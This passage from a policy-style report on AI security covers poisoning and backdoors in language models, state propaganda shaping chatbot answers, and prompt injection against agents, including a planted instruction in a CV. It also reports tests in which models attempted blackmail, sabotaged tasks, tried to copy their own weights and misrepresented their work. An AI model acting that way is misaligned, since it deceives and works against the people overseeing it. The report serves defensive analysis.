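Those researchers planted their backdoors by fine-tuning. The evidence on poisoned pre-training data is mixed. Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, and three of their four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, but did not test whether any backdoor survives realistic post-training.

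Graf and colleagues found that ordinary instruction training removed most of a simple planted bias. They trained small models on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poisoned text raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction training. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect. In the sleeper agents, by contrast, larger models kept more of the planted behaviour. The two studies planted different behaviours in different ways, so a developer can't use either to predict how poisoned web data would affect a leading model.

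A developer that can't remove a backdoor with further training has to go back to a checkpoint from before any poisoned documents were used. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first will appear on average 1/251, or 0.4 per cent, of the way through pre-training. Repeating the rest of a $200 million run would cost about $199 million and cause weeks or months of delay. A developer willing to rely on the finding that 100 documents were too few to create a backdoor could restart from about 40 per cent of the way through and spend about $120 million.

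Poison in post-training data takes less retraining to remove, because the base model is still clean. In both cases the developer first has to find the poisoned material, or the new model will learn from it too. If the corrupted model has already generated training data for later models, the developer has to check those models as well.

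## Can a foreign government influence a model by publishing on the web?

A government can affect a model's answers by publishing large amounts of ordinary-looking news where AI companies collect text and chatbots search. It doesn't need to plant a hidden trigger or recruit anyone inside the developer. There is good evidence that state-controlled media already skews models' answers in some languages. There is weaker evidence that Russia has achieved this on purpose through a network of websites called Pravda.

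### Training and retrieval

An article can reach a model through training if a crawler (a program that automatically downloads web pages) saves it in an archive such as Common Crawl and the developer's filters don't remove it.

An article can also reach a model through retrieval. When a user asks about recent events, the chatbot queries a search engine, and software copies extracts from some of the results into the model's prompt. The model bases its answer on those extracts, without any change to its weights.

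| | Training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months or years, until a model trained on the text comes out | Hours or days, once a search engine lists the page |
| Persistence | As long as the model is in use, and again in later models trained on the same archive | Until the page disappears, falls in the rankings or the developer blocks it |
| Remedy | Filter the data beforehand; afterwards, correct the model with further training or start again | Block the site or rank it lower |

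### The Pravda network

The Pravda network started in April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin social media accounts, in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that exposed the network in February 2024, listed 193 sites, while other researchers counted 97 and 150, according to Libertatea's *Rusia a „infectat” sistemele AI. Ele răspândesc propaganda Kremlinului*. *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* (Desmarais, 2026) gives a newer count of 370 sites, 286 of them active in April 2026.

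The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, examined ten sites and estimated that the whole network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put the 2025 total at 6.3 million.

Yet hardly anyone reads them. Two of the main sites had about 1,000 visitors a month each, compared with more than 14 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, researchers at the American Sunlight Project explain that they suspect the intended audience is AI, and they call this practice "LLM grooming", a term they coined. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

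Dougan's remark shows that some propagandists want to influence models, but it doesn't explain why Pravda's operators publish. The network began seven months before ChatGPT's launch, so its founders probably had another purpose, such as filling search results. They may have started trying to influence models later.

Pravda articles have reached the archives that developers train on. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, found 37 articles from the English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single crawl holds around 2 billion pages, so 40,000 articles would be only 0.002 per cent of one.

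DFRLab couldn't test whether any model had learned from these articles, because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text from before 2024. Instead, it gave the model the first sentence of older propaganda articles and checked whether the model completed the rest. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Common Crawl saved mostly empty pages from a Chinese network called Glassbridge, because those pages load their text with JavaScript, which the crawler doesn't run.

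So publishing in bulk doesn't guarantee that a model absorbs the text, and a model that can complete an article won't necessarily present the article's claims as true when asked about them. DFRLab also argues that only a full retrain can remove absorbed material. This probably overstates the problem for political slant, since Graf and colleagues found that ordinary instruction training removed most of a simple planted bias in their largest model.

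Wikipedia is a less direct route. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. When an editor cites one of these sites for a claim, the claim may reach a model through Wikipedia's own text, even if the developer blocks every Pravda site.

### Why two audits reached such different results

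The best-known figure on Pravda's influence comes from *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which reports NewsGuard's test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48.2 per cent and were inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

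Of 450 chatbot answers, 56 linked to Pravda articles, according to Digi24's *Cele mai populare chatbot-uri de inteligență artificială din lume sunt infectate*. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of those did not link to a Pravda article. Those answers may have drawn on other websites, the training data or the wording of the question.

The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. NewsGuard normally tests each claim with three prompts. An "innocent" prompt asks neutrally whether the claim is true, a "leading" one assumes that it is, and a "malign" one asks the chatbot to help spread it. In April 2026 NewsGuard put ten claims about the Iran war to Mistral's Le Chat in French. Le Chat repeated one of the ten after innocent prompts, seven after leading prompts and nine after malign ones. The combined rate of 57 per cent is a poor guide to what happens when someone simply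 wants to know the truth, because a person who sends a malign prompt already knows the claim and is using the chatbot as a writing tool.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, and for including in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Britain and Switzerland. They put 13 prompts to four separate copies of each chatbot in each country, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 per cent, cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a false claim.

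Alyukov and colleagues attribute the chatbots' citations of Pravda to "data voids", topics on which a search engine finds few reliable pages. Three of their prompts concerned widely debunked claims, and ten concerned obscure ones, including five taken from NewsGuard. All 34 citations came from the obscure prompts. If Pravda had influenced the chatbots more generally, the researchers would have expected citations across all the prompts.

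The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Chatbots cited Pravda in 12 per cent of their answers in NewsGuard's test, and in 11 per cent (34 of 320) of their answers to obscure prompts in Alyukov and colleagues' test. The results differ mainly in how often the chatbots endorsed the false claim, but NewsGuard included malign prompts and some weaker chatbots. Although Alyukov and colleagues asked their questions repeatedly, they used only 13, all in English.

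Deliberate manipulation can also create data voids, as Alyukov and colleagues accept. When someone invents a story, no reliable outlet has written about it yet. The study's results are evidence against the idea that Pravda has changed chatbots' answers about the war in general, but they don't show whether it can get a newly invented story into an answer.

### The audits of 2026

*Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that in late April 2026 Anthropic's Claude repeated three pro-Kremlin claims in 20 answers to innocent and leading prompts. One was that 450 Ukrainians die each month trying to cross a border river to avoid military service. A Russian operation had invented the figure and attributed it to Human Rights Watch, and 11 Pravda sites had spread it. Claude confirmed the figure and cited one of those sites.

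Marchl and colleagues call this a sharp increase, because Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in only 4 per cent of similar tests over the previous year. But with only 20 answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 36 per cent. Marc Faddoul, of the non-profit AI Forensics, suggested to them that news coverage of Pravda may be part of the cause. Search engines tend to rank a page higher when many other pages link to it, so articles that warn about the network may make it easier to find.

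A larger NewsGuard audit in July, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China claims in English and Mandarin. When someone asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot said there was no credible evidence. In Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did slightly worse in English than in Mandarin.

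*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports the most reassuring test. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods and put them to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots failed to challenge the falsehoods less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

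| Test | Chatbots | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | 450, including malign prompts | 33.5% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude only | 20 on pro-Kremlin claims | 15% repeated the claim |
| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | 11 | 220 in each language | 24% repeated the claim in English, 33% in Mandarin |
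| NPR, August 2026 | 6 | 30 questions per chatbot | About 75% debunked the claim |

In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated more than 28 per cent of false claims on news topics in general, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That is close to the rate for Pravda's claims in 2025, though the claims and dates differ. Chatbots may therefore be bad at checking new rumours whether or not a state is promoting them.

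Some products do much worse than others. The Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models, and all four Mistral models scored below 40 per cent at recognising Kremlin lines, as Desmarais reports. Mistral has since told NewsGuard that it filters disinformation sources from its training data and blocks untrustworthy sites. A network's content can still get through on sites that are not blocked. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network, according to The Decoder.

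A controlled experiment shows more directly that retrieved pages change answers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked four models which country owned each of 251 disputed territories. When they supplied state media articles, the answers shifted towards the publishing country's claims. English-language articles aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. When they supplied articles from all the rival claimants, answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia, their standard of accuracy. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less influenced by such articles.

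### How much state media is in the training data

Li and colleagues also measured how much of the text developers collect comes from state media. They matched the web addresses of state outlets against FineWeb, a large public collection of cleaned-up Common Crawl text, and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. State outlets supplied about 0.2 per cent of English pages in 2025, but 7.8 per cent of Belarusian pages and 17.8 per cent of Uyghur ones. The count includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, and broadcasters of this kind supply all of the 7.7 per cent in one form of written Norwegian.

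Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent publishers blocking crawlers, often to stop AI companies from using their work for free. These figures use 2025 labels for every year, which class the parent of Voice of America as government-controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent, so the trend doesn't depend on that classification.

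Counting web addresses misses text copied to other sites. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public training dataset, for long passages that overlapped with about 730,000 articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24 per cent among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions.

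Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. That is about 0.2 per cent of the whole Chinese collection, the same share that Li and colleagues found by counting state outlets' addresses in FineWeb. The datasets and definitions differ, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that counting official sites misses most of the state's wording.

### What the text does to a model

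Waight and colleagues then tested commercial models for traces of this material. They gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media, and the models completed between 3 and 10 per cent of them. The models completed common phrases from the Chinese web no more often, so they had probably seen the state-coordinated material in training.

The researchers tested the effect of such text by giving Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, extra training on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent. The model originally described China as autocratic, but after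 training on 64,000 articles it described China as a democracy.

The 80 per cent figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much. Llama 2 had also been trained on little Chinese text, so there was less to offset the new articles than there would be in a leading model. The comparison with other news is more informative because it suggests that scripted text has an effect of its own.

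Commercial models show the pattern this would predict. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each answer was originally in. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models answering in that language were generally more favourable to governments with tighter control of the media. This last result is a correlation, and public opinion or national culture could explain part of it.

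Those tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated several of them on newer models and found that every model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English.

### Targeting, side effects and obedience

The Chinese articles in these datasets were mostly written for Chinese readers. Waight and colleagues believe that their influence on foreign models has so far been indirect and unintentional. Censorship adds to this influence by removing critical pages that would otherwise have gone into the same archives. The models' answers do change as a result, but it would be wrong to call this an attack on the developers. Pravda is a more likely case of deliberate targeting, though its operators' intentions are uncertain.

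Regulating domestic developers is a separate way for a government to influence models. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek has a legal reason to steer its models' answers. Messing found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be the most favourable to China of nine models in both English and Chinese. Chinese web text should affect a model's answers much more in Chinese than in English, so strong favourability in both languages looks more like the result of the developer's own choices.

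A high rate of false claims doesn't by itself prove that a government has steered a model. Lin and Blachez found that DeepSeek repeated pro-China falsehoods in 40 per cent of answers, but Mistral and the American company You.com, which aren't subject to China's rules, did so in 38 per cent.

### A small effect that sets off no alarm

The evidence suggests that foreign propaganda has a small effect on a model's answers to neutral questions about well-covered events. The risk is higher for obscure topics, newly invented stories, leading questions and languages in which one state dominates the available text. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people ask such questions.

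A propaganda network with almost no readers might still be worth running if a model repeats its claims even rarely. As an invented example, suppose a service answers a billion questions a day, one in 10,000 concerns a planted claim, and a tenth of those answers repeat it. The service would give 10,000 false answers a day. Pravda's English site, by comparison, had about 1,000 visitors a month.

A developer's security team is unlikely to notice any of this, because the crawler is downloading public pages as intended. Nobody steals a password, installs malware or moves data out of the company. Publishing a slanted article is usually legal, so it wouldn't normally count as a security incident under the American definition.

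The people who choose the data and test the model are better placed to notice political bias, which is why Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least concerning way to subvert a model. But evaluators have to ask in the right language, since an English test would have missed the Mandarin answer about the Taiwanese petition.

Developers can also remove state propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers excluded sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text by topic. Filtering by topic matters because excluding listed sites doesn't remove propaganda that has spread elsewhere.

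## Which conventional defences carry over to AI, and which fail?

Most conventional defences carry over to the computers, accounts and buildings around a model, and they would probably have prevented many of the known lapses at AI developers. They carry over less well to the model itself, because engineers can't read what it has learned or correct it line by line, and it can't reliably separate its operator's instructions from other text it reads. Detecting disloyal staff and recovering from theft are old problems that AI makes harder.

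| Defence | What it assumes | What AI changes | What developers can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Managers know what each job needs, and the account holder decides what the account does | Research needs wide access; customers can copy abilities; outsiders can steer AI agents that hold staff permissions | Permissions that expire; limits on agents, enforced outside the model |
| Patching | The fault is in code that an engineer can rewrite | A learned behaviour has no faulty line | Retraining, filters, fewer permissions |
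| Code review | A competent reader can tell what a program will do | Nobody can predict behaviour by reading weights | Repeated testing; review of the training code |
| Hashes and signatures | The file was sound when someone signed it | Training may already have corrupted it | Signed records of data, code and checkpoints |
| Monitoring | Misuse looks different from work | Research is irregular, and a hijacked agent's logs look normal | Independent signals, decoy files, logs that agents can't edit |
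| Recovery | The victim can undo the damage from a clean earlier version | A thief keeps the weights, and nobody may know which version is clean | Stronger prevention; dated records of training |

### The case for treating AI as ordinary software

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a 2023 post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Lai and Spring wrote that "AI is a type of software system". They argued that problems peculiar to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants a car's vision system to misread the road could design an image that confuses the model. But if the server has a known, unpatched flaw, the attacker can break in and change the model's output directly.

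Security agencies still hold that conventional defences apply to AI. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) states that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and advises organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with CISA, the National Security Agency and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) holds that the fundamentals of cyber security still apply to machine learning. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its existing catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

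Hardware keys, prompt patching and checks on suppliers would block many common attacks, whether or not the victim builds AI models. In Verizon's 2025 study of breaches, intruders first got in with stolen credentials in 22 per cent of cases, through software flaws in 20 per cent and by phishing in 16 per cent. Thirty per cent of all breaches involved a supplier or another third party.

RAND's experts identified low-skill ways to obtain research ideas, such as through exposed credentials, and these support the same conclusion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that many measures at their second level have a low cost compared with their benefit. The known lapses at Anthropic, through a contractor's access and a badly configured website system, fit this pattern.

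Even the features said to set AI apart have precedents. Nobody fully understands an operating system with tens of millions of lines of code, and a company can't recall a stolen blueprint. On this view, a developer that spends its time defending against exotic attacks while its staff reuse passwords is making itself less safe.

This is a strong argument for starting with basic security, but the statistics can't show that basic security is enough. Verizon's figures for how intruders first got in leave out breaches caused by employees' misuse or errors. Any count of breaches also includes only those that somebody noticed, so it reflects attacks by criminals better than those by patient spies.

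The agencies themselves concede that AI agents bring new risks. Announcing the joint guidance on 1 May, CISA (2026) named privilege escalation, emergent behaviour and gaps in accountability. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. AI developers are moving in the opposite direction. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes companies using their own models for code review, security monitoring and research, often with access to training infrastructure and weights.

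### Permissions for staff and customers

Access control suits the weights well, since few employees need to read the whole file. Developers can tighten it by granting permissions only for as long as someone needs them, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "just-in-time" access and include from level 3. Suppose an engineer has to open a checkpoint for two hours a week. If her permission is permanent, a thief who steals her credentials can open the checkpoint at any time. If it expires after each session, he has only 104 hours a year, or about 1 per cent of the time. He can still wait for a session or request access in her name, so somebody has to check the requests.

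Restricting access to research ideas is more disruptive, because colleagues can't build on work they can't see. Access control keeps out people without an account, but a company that wants to distil a model can become a customer by opening one account, or thousands. The developer then has to judge what the account holder is doing with the answers, which a permission check can't detect.

### When the account holder is an AI agent

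In an AI agent, a model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as file search, email or a command line. An engineer who asks an agent to repair training code has to let it read the code and run tests, so it often works with permissions much like her own. Permission checks rely on the account holder controlling what the account does, but anyone whose text an agent reads may be able to influence its actions.

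Security specialists call this attack prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* contrasts it with an older attack on websites. A poorly written website inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command, so an attacker can type text that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text.

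A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the operator's instructions and the document for analysis as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, an applicant can hide an instruction in the CV to approve him. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, concludes that this kind of attack, called prompt injection, may never have a complete fix.

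Experiments support his pessimism. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attacks tailored to each one. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most had stopped nearly all attacks in their original tests.

David C therefore recommends accepting that a model is "inherently confusable" and limiting the damage with ordinary software outside it. He credits Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista with the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an engineer's agent could open private code while working only from her instructions, but the surrounding software would withdraw its access to private files once it read a stranger's bug report. This would prevent the agent from fixing the bug, because it needs both the report and the code.

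In 2025 researchers at Google and ETH Zurich built a system, CaMeL, that partly avoids this conflict. It works as follows:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts such as dates or addresses from untrusted text.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
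4. The same software blocks any action that breaks a policy, such as emailing a private file to an address found in a stranger's document.

CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. This loss is modest for office work that a user can specify in advance. It could be much larger in research, where an agent's next step often depends on what it has just read.

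### Agents as insiders

An agent can also do harm without an attacker's help. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government should treat models in sensitive posts as potential insiders, because these models have authorised access and may act against their organisation's wishes. In tests, models have attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights and misrepresented what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests don't show how a model will behave in ordinary use. Four of Anthropic's models also reached real computer systems during testing, which is some evidence from outside the laboratory, though a partner's mistake had made this possible.

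The risk from models differs from the risk from human staff in ways that affect which defences work, so Pistillo and colleagues overstate the likeness when they call the two "functionally indistinguishable". Nobody can bribe a model or threaten its family, but the prospect of prison doesn't deter it either. Background checks are useless for models, but a developer can test a model in thousands of simulated situations before giving it access, which no employer could do with a job applicant. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test, so the value of such tests is uncertain.

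Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, which undermines two-person approval. Suppose a deception gets past a reviewer 5 per cent of the time. Two people judging independently would both miss it 0.25 per cent of the time, but two copies of the same model might both miss it nearly 5 per cent of the time. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a human as well for high-stakes ones. The agents should at least run on different models.

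Ordinary logs are also less useful. In one of the agencies' examples, an organisation gives an agent wide permissions so that it can install software updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee's wouldn't. In a similar case, the records show a trusted agent doing apparently legitimate work.

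Conventional defences cover much of this. Each agent can have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and the system can check the agent's permissions at every action instead of once at the start. This follows NIST's "zero trust" approach, which the agencies refer readers to. Developers can record who asked for each action and keep the logs where agents can't alter them.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission systems for AI agents third among all AI security priorities. One of the paper's authors co-founded Watertight AI, which builds tools for overseeing agents, but the experts agree with the agencies. Pistillo and colleagues add that most American insider-risk rules define an insider as a person. A government department could follow those rules and still leave its AI agents unsupervised. Three of the paper's authors work for Apollo Research, which tests models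 for misbehaviour.

Agents may also make human insiders more dangerous. RAND assumed that a lone insider would have much less expertise than a crime syndicate. But Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. A dishonest employee with such a model would need fewer accomplices. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report how much their internal models would help a malicious insider, but do so confidentially so that insiders can't use the report as a guide.

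### Faults with no line to correct

A model's unwanted behaviour can't be traced to a faulty line of code and rewritten, so a developer needs other ways to stop it. The developer can train the model on better examples, but that may leave a hidden trigger in place. Filters can block suspicious requests, though David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword a request endlessly. Removing the permission that made the behaviour dangerous is more dependable because it works whatever caused the fault, but it makes the agent less useful.

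Checking a repair is also harder than with conventional software. The same prompt can lead an agent to act differently on different occasions, so one successful test proves little. An agent that misbehaves in 1 per cent of attempts has a

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

chance of passing 300 tests in a row. A clean run of 300 tests therefore gives reasonable grounds for thinking that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. At 10,000 tasks a day, that would still allow up to 100 failures daily. And this reasoning holds only if the tests resemble real use. An attacker looks for the unusual prompt that works.

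Code review has the same limit for the weights, but it still works on the programs that train a model. A careful reviewer could notice that someone had weakened a data filter or changed how the software scores answers.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature, like a hash, can't reveal corruption that was already in the file. Ordinary software has the same problem. The SolarWinds intruders inserted their backdoor before the company signed its update, so customers received malicious software with a genuine signature. Once investigators knew about the attack, they could take the update apart, find the malicious code and tell other organisations what to look for. Investigators have no reliable way to find a backdoor in a model's weights like this.

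Developers can make signatures more useful by signing earlier in the process. They can record the hash of the approved dataset, the training code and each checkpoint, and sign each record as training proceeds. Lai and Spring similarly want inventories of a program's components to include AI models and their data. Such records would show if somebody replaced a dataset after approval. They wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned documents already in the dataset when the company approved it, but they would help investigators find every model trained on them.

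Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also call for reproducible builds of important software at level 4. Independent engineers compile the same source code, and if the resulting programs aren't identical, someone may have tampered with the process. Developers can do this for their training software, but doing it for the model itself would require exactly repeatable training, which still needs research.

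### Finding five hostile employees among 5,000

Monitoring depends on misuse looking different from normal work, and in research it often doesn't. Someone who opens unfamiliar code late at night may be stealing it or pursuing an idea. Hostile employees are also rare, which makes them even harder to pick out.

Imagine a company with 5,000 staff, five of them hostile. Its detector flags 90 per cent of hostile employees and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. On average it flags 4.5 hostile people and 0.01 × 4,995 ≈ 50 innocent ones. In general, if b is the share of staff who are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged person is hostile is

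db / (db + f(1 − b)).

Here that comes to 4.5 / (4.5 + 49.95), or about 8 per cent, so about eleven out of twelve flags are wrong. If the company ran the detector every month and its errors were independent, it would flag about 570 innocent employees at least once in a year.

| Change to the example | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| The detector catches every hostile employee | 9% |
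| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 47% |
| The company monitors only 200 people, two of them hostile | 48% |
| A second, independent detector has to agree | 89% |

Catching more hostile employees barely helps, while reducing false alarms helps a great deal. Monitoring a small group works if hostile employees are more common in it. This is plausible for people with access to the model weights, because a foreign service would try to recruit them first. The figure for two detectors is probably too optimistic, because a deadline can make an innocent researcher work late and download unusual files, which would trigger both detectors. If both must agree, they also miss about one of the five hostile employees.

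The 90 per cent detection rate is also optimistic, since a spy may take only what his job already lets him read. If the rate were 30 per cent, only about 3 per cent of flags would be correct.

Decoys avoid some of these problems. A company can plant a false password or a fake project file that nobody has a work reason to open, so anyone who does can be asked why. AI agents make decoys less reliable, since an agent told to search the whole codebase may open them as part of that task. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include compulsory holidays and job rotation at level 4. Whoever takes over the work for two weeks may notice irregularities that the usual employee has been hiding.

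A company can tolerate a low success rate if its first response to a flag is mild. Asking a manager whether the access was for a project takes a few minutes and would clear most of the 50 innocent people. Suspending everyone the detector flags would damage the company more than many leaks would.

Monitoring staff for insider threats also produces false alarms at banks and intelligence agencies, but the rate is probably higher in AI research because researchers' work changes from week to week. Agents are in one respect easier to monitor than people, because a developer can record everything an agent reads and does without invading anyone's privacy, though the logs may be too long for people to read. David C expects an attacker to need several attempts to get a prompt injection right, so a series of failed actions by an agent can serve as an early warning.

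### Recovery after theft or tampering

Nobody can cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels stolen cards. A stolen chemical formula can't be cancelled either, but it is useless without a factory, while a thief with enough chips can run a stolen model the same day. The developer loses less money from the theft as better models come out, but the stolen model can still be used for harm.

After tampering, defenders must decide which version to restore. Ransomware gangs often spend weeks inside a network before they strike, so even ordinary backups may be corrupt. A response team can then reinstall the software from the vendors' originals and restore only the company's data. This approach may not work for a poisoned model, because the data itself could have caused the damage.

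The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can roll back to one known to be good. Rolling back works well when trouble starts straight after an update. It helps much less against a backdoor that may have been there for months, and it doesn't reverse payments the agent has made or restore logs it has deleted.

In Gekker and colleagues' study, experts ranked response plans for AI incidents third for cost-effectiveness. This seems reasonable, since a developer can decide in advance, at little expense, who may shut down an agent, which keys to revoke and whom to tell. Such planning is standard practice and carries over to AI almost unchanged.

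### Differences of kind and of degree

A difference is one of degree if a developer could apply the usual defence more thoroughly and so overcome the difference, or reduce it to a level other industries tolerate. It is a difference in kind if the defence relies on something AI systems lack.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water, lists four long-standing security assumptions that AI challenges: that systems behave within known bounds, networks stay separate, components are open to inspection, and decisions happen at human speed. The review is about infrastructure operators, but the list also applies to AI developers.

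A developer can restore network separation and a human pace by keeping agents off sensitive systems and making them wait for approval before they do anything irreversible. Waiting is inconvenient, but without it an agent that takes one action a second would take 600 in the ten minutes a supervisor might need to notice a problem. These are differences of degree, as are researchers' need for wide access, false alarms and the permanence of theft, which other industries also face. Distillation is another difference of degree, because competitors have always studied products they could buy, although few products reveal so much in normal use.

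Patching, code review and the investigation of a signed but corrupt file all depend on inspection, but engineers can't yet examine a set of weights and establish everything the model will do, however much a developer spends. Training can't guarantee limits on the model's behaviour either, because no known training method reliably stops a model from treating data as instructions. Software outside the model has to set those limits. Better methods for examining models, or a design that keeps instructions apart from data, could change these conclusions.

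CISA's advice to begin with ordinary security still holds for a developer that mainly fears theft, because an intruder who can log in with a stolen password has no need to poison a dataset. The advice is weaker for a company that gives agents wide permissions, because prompt injection can take little more skill than writing a persuasive document. RAND estimated in 2024 that amateurs had a 20 to 40 per cent chance of using a prompt to make an average company's system run their code, and agents now have many more tools that an attacker could misuse in this way.

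## How well protected are the leading developers, and what do the rules require?

None of the leading American developers promised, in their 2025 security frameworks, to stop a determined state from stealing a model. Informed outsiders place the companies at about SL3 or slightly below, which would leave them open to ordinary state espionage. The laws mostly require developers to describe their security and report certain failures, and largely let them choose which attackers to prepare for.

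### What the companies promise

Bengio, Clare and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025 (*International AI Safety Report*, 2026). These frameworks set out how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, and most of these efforts are voluntary. Developers often revise their frameworks, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Developer | Framework | Commitment on theft | Attackers |
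|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | A standard called ASL-3 for its most capable models | Criminals, corporate spies and most staff; excludes states that target it specifically |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Security controls for "High" capability models, with regular outside audits; more for "Critical" ones | No grade of attacker |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do | Those in RAND's definitions |
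| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Restricted access and protection against hacking for high-risk models | No grade of attacker |
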